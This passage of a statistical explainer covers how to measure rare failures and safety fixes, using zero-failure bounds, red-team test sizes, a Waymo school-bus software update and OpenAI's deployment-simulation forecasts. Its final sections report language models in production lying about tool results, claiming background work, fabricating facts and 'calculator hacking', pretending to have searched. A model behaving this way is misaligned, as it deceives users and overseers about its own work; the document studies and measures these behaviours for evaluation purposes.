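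Liu and colleagues also found that power increased when each count depended more strongly on the previous one, from 39% to 60% in one case. This happened because, in their particular model, such dependence makes the intervention's effect grow over time. When autocorrelation comes from the errors instead, it usually reduces power. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, covered series of 10 to 100 periods and found that stronger autocorrelation, shorter series and intervention dates away from the midpoint all required larger effects. Hawley and colleagues, however, found that the intervention date made little difference for sudden steps.

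### Simulating power for one's own series

An operator with a record of past failures can estimate power without relying on someone else's scenarios. Weinberger and Warren (2020), in *Estimating the power to detect a change caused by a vaccine*, describe a procedure that works for any seasonal, overdispersed series of counts:

1. Fit a model to the data from before the intervention, with a trend, a season and a random term for each month that accounts for overdispersion.
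2. Draw a new set of coefficients from the range that the fitted model considers plausible, so that the simulation reflects uncertainty about the trend and season.
3. Calculate the expected counts for the months after the intervention, and add random variation for each month.
4. Multiply those expected counts by the assumed rate ratio, and draw Poisson counts from the results.
5. Join the simulated months to the real ones, and analyse the combined series with the planned model.
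6. Repeat this several hundred times. The share of confidence intervals that exclude a rate ratio of 1 is the estimated power.

They applied the procedure to monthly pneumonia admissions in 27 Brazilian states and districts. Series with more unexplained variation had less power, and removing the first years of data reduced power further. In data from Chile, a gradual 20% reduction in admissions due to a vaccine would be detected 63% of the time with two years of data after the vaccine's introduction, and 83% of the time with three. Their web tool lets an analyst upload a series and run the same calculation.

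These figures describe the best case, because the same model generates and analyses the data. To test the analysis when the model is wrong, the operator can simulate data that break its assumptions, for instance with autocorrelated monthly counts or a seasonal peak that moves from year to year. It should also run the simulation with a rate ratio of 1, meaning the intervention has no effect. If far more than 5% of those results are significant, the planned analysis produces too many false alarms and its power figures are unreliable.

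The approximate formula can help check the simulation program. With two years of data before the filter, one year after it, and a model that includes trend and season, a study of the hypothetical assistant should have about 85% power to detect a halving of failures. A simulation that gave 40% under the same assumptions would probably contain a mistake. One thousand simulated datasets are enough to estimate a power of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

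### When no failures occur

The formula for power does not work if an intervention prevents every failure, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. An operator can still calculate how high the failure rate could be when it has seen none. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

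p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. No failures in 500,000 conversations means the rate is probably below 0.6 per 100,000. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10 million conversations, the operator would have to check 30 million and find none.

A period without failures after an intervention does not prove that the intervention worked. A failure that happens twice a year on average will be absent from 37% of half-years even if nothing changes. With equal exposure before and after, the smallest number of failures that can give a significant result in the exact test is six, all before the intervention, with a p-value of 0.03. The confidence interval for the rate ratio still runs from 0 to 0.85, so the intervention may have prevented as few as 15% of failures. At two failures a year, collecting six would take about three years, and the operator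 would then need another three years without a failure.

Even a perfect filter can fail this test, because the earlier period may contain fewer than six failures. To have an 80% chance of at least six, the operator needs about eight expected failures before the intervention. At 1 failure per 10 million conversations, that means checking 80 million before and 80 million after.

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026), three language models repeatedly called a software tool that the experimenter had programmed to fail at random, at eight known rates from 20% down to 0.01%. At the three lowest, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, no failure occurred in any of the 90 combinations of settings. Mao attributed this to having too few trials and ran a second experiment in which a failure was guaranteed.

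### What a clean test proves

AI companies often test a model on a few hundred harmful requests before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an upper bound on the rate of harmful replies when such a test finds none. For AdvBench, a public test set of 520 requests, the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful reply in 174. For the largest set Kaur examined, which has 2,100 questions, it is 0.14%.

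Whether this is reassuring depends on how common the harm was expected to be. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is p or that it is only half as high. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate. Dividing its probability at the higher rate by its probability at the lower one gives the likelihood ratio

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If p is 0.1%, a clean AdvBench result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who first thought both rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 43%, which is only a small change. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass without a harmful reply 59% of the time.

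Solving for n shows how many requests a clean test needs to support different conclusions:

| Conclusion from a clean test | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

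AdvBench is large enough to support all three conclusions if the harm rate is 1 in 100, but none of them if it is 1 in 1,000. Kaur calculates that with 100,000 requests, even a twofold shift is impossible to detect if p is below about 1.4 per 100,000. A larger sample lowers this limit, so for the hypothetical operator, which checks 6 million conversations a year, it is about 2.3 per 10 million.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur finds that detecting a drop in the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 requests per model. At the 1% rate, that is about 47 expected harmful replies, close to the 49 from the formula above. With AdvBench, the power to detect the same drop is 23%.

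Kaur also claims that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. When AdvBench is used to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful reply. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful replies to the 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.5% would produce between two and three. For rarer harms, a single harmful reply favours the higher rate and is much stronger evidence than a clean test.

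The calculations assume that the requests are independent. In practice, authors of test sets often write many variations of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If m is the number of variations per group and ρ is the correlation between replies within a group, the effective number of requests is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this correction is rough and recommends modeling the correlation itself for the final interval.

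Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model described 4 of 328 requests as leading to a reply more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had generated five replies to each request, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many requests can lead to a harmful reply, but not how often a user who sends one of them would receive one.

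The requests must also resemble those of real users, or a test with no failures is not evidence about ordinary use. An operator that samples its own traffic avoids this problem.

More informative tests need fewer trials. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a skilled attacker who succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine, as much as about 4,400 ordinary requests would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the attacker succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, a failed attack would provide no evidence. Each whole attack counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts that build on one another.

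### Why weak studies exaggerate

When a study has low power, only an unusually large estimate can be significant. Suppose a filter really prevents 20% of failures, and the operator compares two periods of equal exposure.

| Expected failures before | Power | Smallest significant reduction | Average reduction among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13% | 42% | 49% |
| 100 | 32% | 25% | 32% |
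| 354 | 80% | 14% | 22% |

(Calculated with the normal approximation for the logarithm of the rate ratio. The averages exclude the few significant results that point in the wrong direction.)

With 30 expected failures before the filter, every statistically significant reduction is at least twice the true one. About 2% of significant results suggest that the filter increases failures. An operator that tries ten filters and announces only the significant reductions will therefore tend to overstate how well the filters work. When it measures those filters again, it will probably find smaller reductions, even if the filters haven't changed.

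A result that is not significant does not show that the filter failed. If failures fall from 30 to 24, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.47 to 1.37, so the filter may have prevented about half of all failures, or failures may have become more common. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* warns against reading such results as the absence of an effect. It also notes that interrupted time series have no widely accepted standard for calculating sample sizes, and that few published studies discuss their statistical power.

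Before concluding that a filter is not worth keeping, the operator should decide on the smallest reduction in failures that would justify keeping it, then check whether the confidence interval excludes a reduction that large. If the filter has no effect, the operator needs about 315 failures in each period for an 80% chance of ruling out a reduction of 20% or more. For vaccine evaluations, Weinberger and Warren usually report the estimate and its precision rather than calling the result significant or not.

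### Checking the results more than once

An operator worried about safety will not want to wait a year before looking at the data, but each look is another opportunity for a false positive. If the operator tests a useless filter at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 8% with two evenly spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows an operator to look after every failure. Suppose the operator has assigned users at random to two equal groups, one with the filter. If the filter has no effect, each new failure is equally likely to occur in either group. If it halves failures, the probability is 1/3 for the group with the filter and 2/3 for the group without it. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each failure:

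- If the failure occurs without the filter, multiply the score by (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 4/3.
- If it occurs with the filter, multiply the score by (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

The score measures how much better the failures so far fit a halving than no effect. The operator stops and concludes that the filter works if the score reaches 32, and stops without that conclusion if it falls to 0.21. These limits come from dividing 80% by 2.5% and 20% by 97.5%. They keep the chance of concluding that a useless filter works to about 2.5%, the same as in one direction of an ordinary two-sided test, and give about 80% power to detect a halving.

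With 20 failures in the group without the filter and 6 in the group with it, the score is 28. One more failure without the filter raises the score to 37, and the operator can release the filter to everyone. If the filter halves failures, the test needs about 45 failures on average, compared with 73 for a comparison of fixed size. If the filter is useless, the test needs fewer than 30, compared with 98. Because both groups go through the same season, the probabilities stay the same throughout the year.

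A filter can still have an effect when the score reaches the lower limit. If the true reduction is 20%, the score tends to fall, because a reduction that small looks more like no effect than like a halving. An operator that cares about smaller reductions should test for one of those instead of a halving, which requires more failures. The test also requires failures to be independent, so repeated uses of a successful trick by the same user should count as one failure.

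The estimate when a study stops usually exaggerates the benefit. In the example, 6 failures against 21 give a ratio of 0.29, even if the true ratio is 0.5. A small held-back group can provide a better estimate afterwards.

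## Did a software update stop Waymo robotaxis passing school buses?

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The update did not end the violations. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 before Waymo had updated all its cars and five in the eight weeks afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the update made violations rarer, because there were few of them and they could happen only when school buses were running.

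### The update and the recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses and mails a citation to the owner of any car that passes one illegally.

Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way.

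| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School starts in Austin |
| Mid-September | The faulty release reaches most of Waymo's cars |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a video from Atlanta |
| 5 November | Waymo begins to install the fix |
| 14 November | Austin's 19th violation |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 1 December | Austin's 20th violation |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
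| 11, 13 and 19 December, 12 January | Four more violations, 24 in all |
| 14 January and 25 March 2026 | Two further incidents |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of the recall |

The dates of the first 19 violations come from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 20th from FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, and the next four from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The December recall was a legal filing, not a second fix, because every affected car already had the new software. An analyst who used the recall date as the start of the intervention would count a violation by an updated car as one from before the fix.

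### What each side claims

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the fix sufficient, declined to suspend service around schools, and reported that no collisions had resulted from the defect.

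Austin ISD's lawyers had asked for that suspension on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. One car had driven on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

These positions do not directly contradict each other. Waymo could have a lower violation rate than human drivers and still be unable to give the guarantee the district wanted. The district also did not need to show that the rate had stayed the same, because it argued that children should not be exposed to a known danger while Waymo worked on it.

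Two federal agencies are investigating, but neither has published a conclusion about whether the update worked. NHTSA can require recalls, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines probable causes and issues recommendations.

### Nineteen violations before and five after

Without data on how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses, the best available measure of exposure is the number of school days. Leaving out weekends and Labor Day gives 64 school days from 19 August to 17 November. From 18 November to 13 January there were about 26, assuming a week off at Thanksgiving and two weeks at Christmas. Staff training days would lower both numbers slightly.

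There were 19 violations in 64 school days (0.30 per day) before the fix was complete and 5 in 26 (0.19 per day) afterwards, a rate ratio of 0.65. The exact test for two counts gives a p-value of 0.53 and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.19 to 1.8. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about 80% in the violation rate after the update to a rise of 80%.

Dividing by calendar days would have given a ratio of 0.42. More than a third of that apparent improvement comes from days when the buses were not running, because the second period contains most of the holidays.

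The old rate would produce about eight violations in 26 school days, so a drop would be statistically significant only if there were zero or one. An update that prevented three quarters of violations would produce a count that low less than half the time. With 19 violations before the update, a study would need about 115 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate. At the halved rate, that many violations would take more than four school years to occur.

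Small errors in the count also matter, because leaving out one of the five later violations would lower the ratio from 0.65 to 0.52. One of those five is dated 13 December, a Saturday, so either the bus was on a special trip or the date is wrong. The local broadcaster KXAN counted 22 violations up to 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, while the dates above give 23.

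### When the fix took effect

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made certain software updates. The district took this to mean that the fix was in place, and counted five violations after that date as evidence that the fix did not work. But according to the recall notice, Waymo only began installing the fix on 5 November and did not reach every car until the 17th, so all five violations could have involved cars with the old software.

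The choice of date changes the direction of the estimated effect:

| Start of the intervention | Before | After | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November, installation complete | 19 in 64 school days | 5 in 26 | 0.65 | 0.19–1.8 |
| 5 November, Waymo's letter | 14 in 56 | 10 in 34 | 1.18 | 0.47–2.8 |
| Installation period left out | 14 in 56 | 5 in 26 | 0.77 | 0.22–2.3 |

(All counts are for Austin up to 13 January 2026.)

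The third row is the fairest comparison because it counts the installation period toward neither version. That period was also unusually bad, with five violations in eight school days, so some of the improvement in the first row could be regression to the mean. The baseline is still imperfect because it includes several weeks before the faulty release reached most cars.

Waymo could learn more from the installation period because it knows which software each car was running. Suppose updated cars accounted for half of the encounters with stopped buses during that period. If the update had no effect, the chance that all five violations involved the old software would be 1 in 32. That split would be better evidence than the comparison of 19 with 5, because both groups of cars met the same buses on the same days.

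### Why "most came after" is not a rate

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an account of the filing on the website Bot Mutiny, reports that the agency found "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the totals are confidential.

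This doesn't show that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. Austin had about 170 school days between 17 November 2025 and 6 November 2026, compared with 64 between the start of school and the fix. If the rate of violations per school day had stayed the same, 73% of them would have happened after the fix, and even if the update had halved the rate, 57% would have. Most violations would have come after the fix unless the rate had fallen by more than 62%.

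The calculation depends on when NHTSA's count begins. The agency had asked Waymo for incidents from the previous three years. If the count began well before August 2025, the period before the fix is longer, and it would be more worrying if most of the incidents came after it.

The filing also suggests that the public may not know about every incident. Austin reported 19 violations before the fix was complete. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). If NHTSA counted all 25, at least 26 more would have to come after the fix to make a majority, but only seven are publicly known in Austin. The agency must have left out some of the earlier incidents or learned of unpublicized ones. Its summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, which suggests that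 it did not count every violation there in the same way.

### No citations since March

In response to the recall query, Waymo pointed to significant improvements and said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is consistent with Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, which dates the latest known incident in Austin to 25 March. No independent source has confirmed Waymo's claim about citations.

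The claim covers more than seven months, but only about 100 school days. The summer break lasts from about the end of May to mid-August. Classes had not yet resumed on 17 August, when *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) described preparations for the first day. Even a robotaxi that ignored every stop arm would have received few or no citations during the break, so the lack of citations in those weeks is almost no evidence about the software.

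The school days in spring and autumn are more informative. At the pre-fix rate, 100 school days would have brought about 30 violations. But a period that starts just after the last known violation will always look good, so it is fairer to count from 18 November 2025. Seven incidents are known since then, against about 50 expected at the old rate, which gives a rate ratio of 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.34). If the list is nearly complete and Waymo's cars met stopped buses about as often as before, violations became much rarer over the year.

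However, the November update may not account for most of the improvement. Six of the seven incidents after it happened in the first 27 school days, up to 14 January, and only one happened in the roughly 143 school days that followed. Choosing the dividing date after the incidents were known somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern suggests that the largest improvement came in January or later. Waymo kept working on the problem after the update. In December, the district lent it seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, and Waymo told The Independent that it was reviewing data on different light patterns and conditions.

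Reporting could also have changed. The district released videos and running totals in autumn and winter, but there is no comparable public record for the spring. If the district stopped announcing violations, missing data could explain part of the apparent improvement.

### Fleet growth, bus stops and cameras

School days are only a rough measure of exposure, because a larger fleet will meet more buses per day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated that about 2,000 cars were using the affected driving system in October 2025. The December recall covered 3,067 cars, a different recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 according to NHTSA, and the recall query covers 2,895. These figures do not show how fast the Austin fleet grew, because they are national and each counts the cars covered by a particular investigation or recall.

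If fleet growth increased encounters with stopped buses by 30% after the fix, the ratio of 0.65 per school day would become 0.50 per encounter, with a still-wide interval of 0.15 to 1.4. Fleet growth would also make the improvement since March larger per encounter.

Bus routes also changed. To save money, the district replaced neighbourhood stops for secondary students with central ones for the school year starting in August 2026 (Shen, 2026, *Austin ISD moves to 'hub' bus stops for secondary students*). A week later, it restored the neighbourhood stops for middle schools (Shen, 2026, *Austin ISD restores neighborhood bus stops for middle schoolers*). With fewer stops, robotaxis would have fewer chances to pass a stopped bus, so citations could fall without any change in software.

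Austin's camera data is better than most incident reports, but people still have to review the footage. Bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The district found the pattern when the Atlanta incident prompted it to check its recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If reviewers then paid more attention to robotaxis, they may have caught a larger share of violations after the update than before it, which would make the update look less effective than it was.

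Review also takes time. The district learned of three of the first 19 violations only after 18 November, although all three had happened by the 14th. An analyst counting on the 18th would have found 16. The same delay could have made the mid-January count too low.

Citations to other drivers could help correct for some of these changes. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August. Those drivers passed the same buses under the same cameras, so a monthly count of their citations would show whether changes in bus stops or camera review had affected the number of recorded violations. The comparison would not correct for growth in Waymo's fleet, and it would mislead if human drivers had changed their behaviour.

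The same figures cannot confirm Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers. Its 19 violations were about 0.3% of the citations, so its robotaxis did better than other vehicles on average only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Nobody has published that share. Waymo's often repeated figure of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians does not measure how often its robotaxis illegally pass school buses.

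### Was the defect removed?

The violation on 1 December showed that Waymo's cars could still pass stopped school buses after the update. We would need many violations to establish that their rate had changed.

Cars can pass a school bus for reasons other than the defect described in the recall, so later passes don't show that the defect was still there. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

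In that case the car correctly stopped, but a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Correcting how the car predicts other road users would not have prevented the violation. It still belongs in the count, because a child at the bus stop faces the same danger whatever the cause. If an update makes cars send more requests to assistants, its effect on safety depends partly on how well the assistants answer.

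Some violations before the fix also appear to have had other causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 were from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations had not been linked to the defect. Atlanta's first reported incident was in May, three months before the faulty release.

If the update removed the defect completely and changed nothing else, the seven violations from other causes in the first 64 school days would lead us to expect about three in the following 26. Five or more would happen by chance about one time in six. The later violations are therefore compatible with either a complete or a partial repair of the defect.

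Investigators could answer this question from the cars' logs, but not from statistics. If even one updated car stopped for a school bus, classified it as an obstruction and drove on, the defect was still present. If every later incident had a cause other than this defect, the fix may have worked as designed but been too narrow to stop cars from passing buses. NHTSA's recall query is meant to determine what caused the incidents after the fix.

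### Data that would settle the rate

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the information needed to tell whether the update worked. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requested the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version involved in each incident, and details of any remote assistance. Waymo's answers are not public.

To calculate a failure rate for each version, an analyst would also need the number of encounters by date, city and software version. A total for each car is not enough, because the same car ran both the old and the new software. The log should include encounters in which the car behaved correctly. It should not depend only on the car's own detection of buses, because a car that fails to detect a stop arm might not record the encounter. Matching the cars' positions with the buses' locations and stop-arm records would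 avoid this problem.

Better exposure data would remove bias from the Austin comparison but would hardly narrow its interval, because the width depends mainly on the number of later violations, which is only five. To narrow the interval, Waymo would have to include more failures, from other cities and from its own monitoring. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect, on 22 September, came from this monitoring and had not led to a citation. A consistent count of all such events would probably be much larger than the number of citations.

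Waymo could also test both versions in simulations of recorded encounters. This would compare them on the same buses and streets without putting children at risk, but it would miss errors by remote assistants unless the test included the assistants. Tests with real buses are more realistic but cover far fewer encounters. If a car approached a bus 100 times without a violation, its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 3%.

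## Measuring fixes to language models in use

Waymo would need recordings from its cars to test two software versions on the same encounters with school buses. A chatbot operator can run the equivalent test by storing conversations and having another model answer them. OpenAI has used such tests alongside production data, which record the replies users received.

### The 65–80% claim

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, OpenAI claimed that replies falling short of its guidelines in sensitive conversations had become 65–80% rarer. The range comes from production traffic, but the company also published two kinds of test on difficult conversations:

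| Topic | Fall in undesired replies, production | Desired replies on hard cases, automatic grader | Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

(The production and automatic figures compare the update with the version of 15 August 2025. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model.)

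On the hard cases, undesired replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The reduction was 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. These numbers differ from the production figures because they come from different conversations.

OpenAI used both kinds of data because the relevant conversations are rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a million random messages would contain about 100. There were more than 1,000 hard cases per topic, and the August version gave over 700 undesired replies to those about psychosis and mania. At 5 undesired replies per 100,000 in ordinary use, collecting 700 would take 14 million replies.

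However, hard cases can favour the newer model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these cases around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so they tested the update on its predecessors' weaknesses rather than its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. Earlier models could be expected to do worse because the attacks were designed to defeat them.

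The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The addendum scores whether replies broke OpenAI's policies, not whether they fully met its guidelines. By that measure, unsafe replies fell by 47% in the self-harm intent category and by 44% in the self-harm instructions category.

The production figures are closer to what users experience but harder to check. OpenAI published no counts, confidence intervals or sampling dates for them. The self-harm figure also covers "additional safeguards" that OpenAI introduced along with the model, so it does not isolate the effect of the update.

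If OpenAI compared the two versions while each was in use, the earlier data start in the summer holidays and the later data come from the school term. Season alone would have to cut the failure rate by nearly two thirds to produce the result, about as much as the hypothetical assistant's rate fell from January to July. A seasonal drop that large is unlikely between August and October, but a smaller seasonal effect could have made the update look better or worse than it was.

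OpenAI's May 2026 follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, gives no production rates. It describes training ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up gradually, and using short notes to carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. In long conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

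These percentages describe a rise in safe replies, so they are not comparable with the 65–80%, which describes a fall in unsafe ones. A 50% rise could take safe replies from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of unsafe replies, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters. OpenAI did not give the starting levels.

### Forecasting failure rates from old conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a method for estimating production rates before release, which they call deployment simulation:

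1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for unknown kinds of failure, and fix the instructions for grading every kind of interest.
4. Grade the replies. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies from the new model in the same way and compare.

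The production data consisted of about 1.3 million conversations, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of its three predecessors. They came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories, 11 covered prohibited or harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to work in the background.

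The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before they looked at the production results. The main analysis uses the later forecasts, which nobody could have adjusted to fit those results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts retrospectively.

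Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very accurate and others were far off:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Support for extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |

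(Rates are per 100,000 replies.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three models whose behavior was forecast. In the 13 cases where the failure rate for a prohibited-content category changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12. OpenAI's existing test on hard prompts got 7 right. For extremism, that test found no failures in any of the four models, although the production rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

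Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others under every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simple rule of reusing the old rate. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where reusing the old rate must be wrong by at least that much, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. An operator does not know before release which categories will change.

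This test provides little information about rare failures. It scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual count, so common failures dominate the average. Fabricated facts counted about 700 times as much against the simulation as self-harm did. Calculator hacking also had a large effect, and without it the two methods would have scored almost the same.

The simulation outperformed the hard-prompt test (p = 0.047), with better forecasts in 6 of 9 categories. But the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the results, which raised the p-value from 0.006, and they do not regard the final result as confirmatory.

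### The 21-fold error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate of this behavior tripled from 11.0 with GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, although the simulation had predicted a steep fall. The actual rate with GPT-5.4 was 21 times the predicted rate.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own production conversations again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between these replies and the real ones had to come from the test environment or chance. The comparison showed that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software generating the test replies differed from the production software, and they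 have since fixed this.

Calculator hacking also provides evidence for the method, because an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model with which it first appeared. This is weak evidence that the search would find other new kinds of misaligned behaviour, since calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind the researchers knew of in these deployments. For GPT-5.4, they assumed that the search would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. It found none, which under that assumption rules out new kinds more common than about 3 per 100,000.

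### Weekly variation and one rare category

For the median category, failure rates varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between successive models. The opposite was true for the quarter of categories with the largest variation. Williams and colleagues caution that system-prompt updates may have caused some of the weekly differences.

Chance also changes the measured rate from week to week. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 span about seven weeks, or 27,000 a week. At 5 per 100,000, unsafe self-harm advice would occur once or twice a week, so its measured rate could double or fall to zero without any change in the model or its users. Fabricated facts would occur about 72 times a week, and chance would change that count by only 12%.

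The full samples are still small for rare failures. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of unsafe self-harm advice fell 26%, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000. The stated sample sizes imply about 10 cases in 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 26 in 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.53 and an interval of 0.35 to 1.7 for the rate ratio. To detect a 26% reduction with 80% power, OpenAI would have to grade about 4 million replies from each model.

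The study gives a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremism under GPT-5, but a single case in 200,000 would be 0.5 per 100,000, so some samples may have been larger than stated. If the GPT-5.2 sample contained 800,000 replies, the interval for self-harm would still run from about 0.4 to 1.2 per 100,000.

The rise in extremism from 0.8 to 4.6, or from about 2 cases to 32, is significant on its own (p = 0.02). But with 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one p-value this low is about one in three even if no rate has changed. The samples also come from different times of year, so even a definite rise would not show that the model caused it.

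### Why replay removes the season

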